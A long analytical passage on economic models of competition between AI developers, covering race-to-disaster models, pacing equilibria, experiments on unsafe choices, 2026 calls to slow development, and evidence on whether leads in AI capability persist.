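Competition may be poor at removing overspending among firms, even though they have accountants and can go bankrupt. In the two-player lottery, suppose one firm spends 0.43 and its rival spends the equilibrium amount of 0.25. The overspender wins 63% of the time and makes an average profit of 0.20, compared with 0.25 if both had spent the equilibrium amount. The rival's average profit falls further, to 0.12. A firm that cares too much about winning can therefore outlast a more sensible competitor, at least when its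 investors judge it against its rival.

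## Race models with a shared risk of disaster

In a patent race, a leader's progress harms only its rivals. Recent models of competition between AI developers add the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. This risk grows as the leader advances the technology, so the leader may have a reason to slow down that is absent from patent-race models.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. Each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Developers are tempted to cut corners because arriving first is valuable, and disaster is more likely when they know too much about a rival's progress.

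Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on that work with two states that each choose between pausing and racing. They assume racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough and race if they fear it too little. In one intermediate case, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The follower then works harder than the leader, but each state chooses only once, so the model cannot show what happens as the gap closes.

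### A leader that lets its rival catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, follow the race over time. (Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on epsilon-preemption.) At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. A firm's capability A is all the progress it has made so far. Research has no direct cost, and firm i earns profits at the rate

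e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may rise with the leader's distance above the threshold. The risk depends only on the leader's position, so a follower can work at full speed without adding to it.

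Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed, so the gap between them never changes. In pacing, the follower goes at full speed while the leader holds back, either pausing above the threshold or moving up with it. Once the firms are level, both keep to the threshold.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this figure, both firms prefer to race, and pacing cannot last. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival always races, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, both firms would rather pace together, but neither gains by slowing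 down if it expects the other to keep racing, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

For example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, the discount rate is 30%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 10%. The table gives the value of each firm, in years of its current profits, when the firms are level and start on the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
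|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 | 4.00 | Racing |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing |

Now suppose the hazard is 9% and one firm is on the threshold, a year of full-speed work ahead of the other. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival draws level in two years. The leader's position is worth 3.70 if both firms then pace, but 3.40 if the rival races on and the leader has to start racing again. Never slowing down is worth 3.45. The leader therefore lets its rival catch up only if it expects the rival to stop there. (These figures come from an example in the paper, with time converted to years and a constant hazard in place of an equivalent rising one.)

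The older models lack this source of catch-up. The leader here eases off because staying ahead of a racing rival would take it past the safety threshold, whereas in Doraszelski's model it does so because its past work may win the race anyway.

Large leads can last, however. In the example, a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead keeps racing even though its rival would pace after drawing level. The leader already earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower and would lose too much by waiting. Pausing late is also unattractive, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. Two level firms would rather keep racing once they are more than about seven months of full-speed work past the threshold.

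The follower's persistence depends on the assumption that research costs nothing. Giving up would save it no money, so the model has no discouragement effect. If research were expensive, a distant follower might quit, and the leader could then pace itself without losing its lead.

Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to dangers later in the race. In the perpetual race of Liu, Mian and Sufi, by contrast, patience makes the leader pull away.

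### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies often have more capable systems in their laboratories than they have released. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for L years before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races too.

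In the example, a 9% hazard sustains pacing as long as the lag is no more than about six years. With a 6% hazard, the longest lag that sustains it is under eleven months. Pacing is therefore most fragile when the hazard is only just large enough to justify it. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper one.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. But in their model with a lag, a system poses no risk until its developer deploys it. In May 2026, METR published a report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If such risks are large, racing in secret endangers a firm sooner than it does in the model.

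Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals was dangerous, whereas here it helps. Developers in their model choose only once, so knowing about a rival can affect how much they skimp on safety but cannot help them enforce an agreement. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response can deter the rival from doing so.

### When stopping is permanent

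In the earlier paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms develop at full speed until they stop for good. The hazard comes from developing more advanced technology rather than from using existing technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. At that point, a firm can safely stop first because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

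In one example, firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 years, while two competing firms may continue for as long as 3.5 years.

If news of a stop is delayed, it can be an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although there may also be equilibria in which they stop. In the paper's main numerical example, where the discount rate is 10% a year, the news must take 15 years on average to arrive for racing until disaster to be an equilibrium. Even if the hazard were only just high enough to make stopping worthwhile, the delay would have to be about five years.

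Doubts about whether the rival is rational matter at much shorter delays. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race forever. In the same example, if news takes three years to arrive on average, in one equilibrium rational firms stop at once. If it takes one year, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes profitable.

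Faster news has this uneven effect because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting. When news takes three years, a firm would lose too much by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it may trust its rival and stop without proof. When news takes a year, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. When news takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough.

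### How the contest and the shared hazard speed up the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) gives illustrative figures for the effect of competition. In the model, three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three.

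The racing laboratories finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

Two forces separate these outcomes. One is the contest, since a laboratory that gets ahead takes part of the prize from its rivals. The other is the shared hazard, since each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. Gan measures both by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule the answer is the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25%. For N racing laboratories it is

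Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ is the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories this comes to about 8.3%, of which the contest supplies 7.5 points. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force at a time.

| Forces at work | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
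| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, so the contest explains 91% of the difference. If he removes the shared hazard first, the contest explains only the remaining 39%. The average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the shared hazard multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed.

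These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes the value of the prize, the growth of computing power and how the hazard is split between developing AI and using it. He then chooses κ so that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research. He therefore assumes the speed of the race instead of predicting it, and attributes to the contest whatever the other forces can't explain. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ fits.

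The model is also of little use for studying leaders and followers. The laboratories are identical and set their research shares once, so none can respond to falling behind.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had them play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved it one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner that had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything. This risk reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% only if the winner had chosen Unsafe in every round.

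Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants in 172 pairs, the clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. This association was barely significant if the analysis included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates link being further ahead to slightly more Unsafe choices. Players' choices also affect their positions, since those who choose Safe more often tend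 to fall behind. The experiment therefore cannot establish that falling behind makes people less careful.

It also does not test the mechanism in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A player's Unsafe choices endanger only that player, so there is no shared disaster that a leader could avoid by slowing down.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and a version with three to five players. In the larger races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. Other models behaved differently. In a test of how well it understood the game, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The researchers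 call their findings exploratory, and the results are better evidence about the prompts and models than about how AI companies would behave.

### The calls for slower progress in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the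 established companies' profits.

The January remarks describe the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm would slow down if it expected the others to do so. They are weak evidence that the companies are in that position, since a firm that intended to race regardless could say the same without giving anything up. If the companies are in the middle case, a credible promise about what followers will do after catching up could be enough to change the outcome. Such a promise would matter most to the leader, which gives up its advantage first.

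On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. In his model, even if audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing laboratories would respond by moving more computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety effort.

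Restraint by a single laboratory does little better in his model. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. They finish about four years before the restrained laboratory, whose chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

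## Which assumptions fit the race toward automated AI research

AI companies are trying to build AI systems that can do the companies' research with little or no human work. None of the economic models above covers every part of this race, so we have to check their assumptions one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from outsiders who can test only released AI models.

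### What effort costs and who pays for it

The usual assumption that each increase in speed costs more than the last fits chips and electricity. The stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). But new hardware takes years to build, so a company that wants far more chips next month has to outbid others for existing ones. Local opposition also ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

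Companies can redirect the chips they already have much faster than they can get new ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With each further shift, companies sacrifice more, since they take chips from experiments or paying customers.

In the tug-of-war model, a small lead is less decisive when costs are steep, so the shortage of chips should reduce the leader's advantage over a few months. Over several years, the company that can order the most chips has the advantage.

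A follower may also need much less computing power to reach the same level of capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.7 eight and a half months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power for training as OpenAI did, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

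A leader has an advantage if its revenue pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. They also note that most of the companies' spending depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. A follower can therefore keep going as long as investors think it might catch up.

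Revenue also depends on more than the top score. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Anthropic had regained first place on the ECI only that June, for the first time since 2024, according to the news site ProPakistani. It had built most of that business while another company held the top score.

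The spending required could still drive some firms out of the race. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If staying near the front requires spending on this scale every year, a company that loses its investors may have to quit, as in the 1983 model of preemption.

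### The prize and the finish line

Unlike firms in a patent race, AI companies currently share a market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes model ratings based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 22-point lead would be expected to win 53% of comparisons.

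The firm in second place can therefore still earn good profits, as it does under Cournot competition in Vickers's model of a series of patents, where the follower takes the lead if the gap is modest. But Stanford HAI also reports that competition is shifting towards cost and reliability. If buyers saw AI models as interchangeable and chose on price, the market would be closer to Vickers's Bertrand case, in which the leader outbids the follower for every patent.

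Company heads talk about an automated AI researcher as something like a finish line. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI expects one by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". If building one first brought a lasting lead, the competition would resemble a multi-stage race for one large prize, a kind of race that favours the leader.

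The threshold may be hard to identify, however. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A company might gain most of the benefit gradually, without crossing a clear threshold.

Companies also earn revenue along the way by selling the models they build. In the two-stage race, the leader stopped outworking the follower once each firm's reward for finishing the first stage reached a third of the final prize. Nobody knows whether today's revenue is worth a third of what automated research would bring, but that revenue is large enough to give a follower a reason to continue even if it expects to finish second.

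### Whether better models speed up the next ones

Past work carries over partly because staff use existing models to build the next ones. Like other tools, these models multiply the effect of present effort, which gives the leader more reason to keep working.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under high-level human supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude is at least a close collaborator in over 90% of the work but isn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

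These shares don't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, but the slowest remaining steps limit the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people.

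The evidence on pace is thinner. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR judged that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic has said only that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Epoch AI found a sign of faster work at OpenAI in contributions to the company's coding tool, Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

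Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any more people or chips. By their figures, one more ECI point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. Further improvements are then harder to find, so keeping the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

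Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people who feel faster may be doing extra tasks that AI does well but that weren't worth doing before (METR 2026, a survey of technical workers). However, an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models add.

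The 15% threshold applies if doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite estimates in which the return on research effort is 1.2 to 1.9 times as high. At 1.9 times, the threshold falls to about 8%, below the estimated gain of 9%. We can be fairly confident that better models help build the next ones, but much less confident that the process already sustains itself.

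The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median answer was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Those answers concern the pace of progress, which could speed up for every company at once.

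### Would automation lengthen a lead?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that once AI systems do most of the research, a company's pace of progress depends only on how good its systems are at research, so any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Pistillo and colleagues quote one company's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Cunningham and colleagues also think that small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability.

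Whether the lead grows depends on whether we measure it in capability or in time. Suppose two companies have equal resources, each gains 15 points of capability a year, and the follower is 5 points, or four months, behind. Once a company reaches a certain level, automation doubles its pace. The leader gets there first and gains 10 points in the four months before the follower arrives. The gap has doubled from 5 points to 10, but the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader.

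If the pace of research depends only on a company's own capability and both companies have the same resources, self-sustaining acceleration widens the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in time, however much the pace increases. If research slowed down instead, the gap in capability would shrink. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a slowdown in which shortages of chips or energy stall progress, though Anthropic thinks it unlikely.

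To lengthen its lead in time, the leader needs something the follower won't have when the follower reaches the same level, such as more chips. If both companies were past the point of automation, and the leader gained 36 points a year because of its extra chips while the follower gained 30, a four-month lead would grow to about five and a third months after a year. Copying by the follower would shorten the lead.

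The doctrine's claim that the pace depends solely on AI systems leaves out other resources, such as computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite researchers who think a company with the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. Chan and colleagues list three other things that could slow progress: a shortage of data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

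A constant lead in time could still be dangerous for the follower. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A rival would gain little from reaching the same level four months later if the leader had already acted. Chan and colleagues also say that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, so they don't treat a lasting lead as inevitable.

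### What spreads to followers and what stays hidden

Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A gap of 8 points suggests that the delay may be longer than four months, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than eight months after GPT-5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the ECI in June 2026, a level that closed models had passed seven months earlier. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

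Open models don't seem to be steadily closing the gap with closed models either. Epoch AI previously estimated that they were three months behind, and in October 2026 its *Open-weight models* page reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills. By Stanford HAI's measure, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

The delay reflects more than copying, because the companies that make open models also do their own research. But any company can start from an open model once it is released, so one that has fallen years behind can catch up to within several months of the leaders, much as leakage lets an inactive follower advance in the model of Liu and colleagues.

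Open models also limit how much a laboratory can earn from a lead. Cloutier and colleagues write that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. In Gan's model, open source removes the contest because no laboratory can get ahead, so the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. When open models lag by several months, however, a laboratory can still get ahead for a while.

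Rivals can test a model once it is on sale, but they see much less of what a company uses internally. In April, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that the new model represented more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. The next Opus model in Epoch AI's public table, released the same month, scored less than one point above Opus 4.6, so anyone judging Anthropic by that table would have badly underestimated it.

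Rivals learn about some of this hidden progress from announcements. A lead they don't know about can't discourage them, so secrecy helps keep followers in the race.

The table sets out the assumptions and the pattern each one favours.

| Assumption | What we know about AI companies | Pattern it favours | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | Chips and power are hard to add quickly, and catching up seems cheaper than leading | Weaker increasing dominance | Moderate |
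| Revenue pays for research | It buys chips, but investors fund most spending | Increasing dominance | Weak |
| Prize | Several companies share the market | Action-reaction, unless competition is mainly on price | Moderate for now |
| Stages | Each model earns money, and a finish line may lie ahead | Action-reaction before the line, increasing dominance if crossing it brings a lasting lead | Weak |
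| Carry-over | Models help build their successors, probably not yet enough to sustain acceleration | Increasing dominance in capability | Firm on direction, weak on size |
| Spillovers | Open models follow after roughly four to eight months | Action-reaction, or at least a limit on leads | Moderate |
| Visibility | Rivals see released models and only part of internal progress | Followers stay in the race | Moderate |

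A leader that fears a shared disaster may also slow down, which favours action-reaction whatever the other assumptions imply.

### Seventeen changes at the top

Epoch AI's record of top scores seems to show action-reaction clearly. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. This looks like the constantly changing leadership that Vickers described.

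However, the count appears to include cases in which a company replaced its own model. Epoch AI's scores give this sequence of records for the most recent part of the period:

| Date | Model with the new top score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
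| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

The lead passed from one model to another six times. The company already in front set the new record in four of those cases, and a different company did in the other two. By Vickers's test of who makes the next advance, these months look more like increasing dominance than action-reaction, though six changes are too few to establish either pattern.

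Some of the changes are also too small to trust. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day and scored within 0.3 points of each other. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but in Epoch AI's later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error on each score is several points, so we can't tell which model was better.

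Even real changes in which company leads might only reflect the timing of releases, as with the disk drive makers that took turns launching new products. Suppose three companies improve at the same steady pace and each releases a model every 21 weeks, seven weeks after the company before it. Every release sets a record, so a different company takes the lead every seven weeks, even though none is ever ahead in the laboratory.

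The public record can show the lead changing hands even if one company is always ahead inside the laboratories. If one of the three were always five weeks ahead of the others, both rivals would still overtake its latest public model before it released the next. If it were ten weeks ahead, one rival still would. Pauses for safety, like those of 2026, also shift release dates and distort the record further.

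Unreleased models make the problem worse. A FutureSearch forecast about OpenAI's next major model describes companies releasing models every two to six weeks and often overtaking one another, while rivals hold back stronger internal models. A company that responds to a competitor's launch by releasing a model it already had will appear to have caught up in a few weeks, even though it did no extra research in that time.

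The record is better evidence that several companies are close together than that followers work harder. If one company had been a year ahead of its rivals and had released its best models promptly, they could not have taken the top score from it.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems because the gaps are larger than the intervals between releases. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Chinese companies kept competing without taking the lead. This fits neither a race in which distant followers give up nor one in which they can take the lead with a single discovery.
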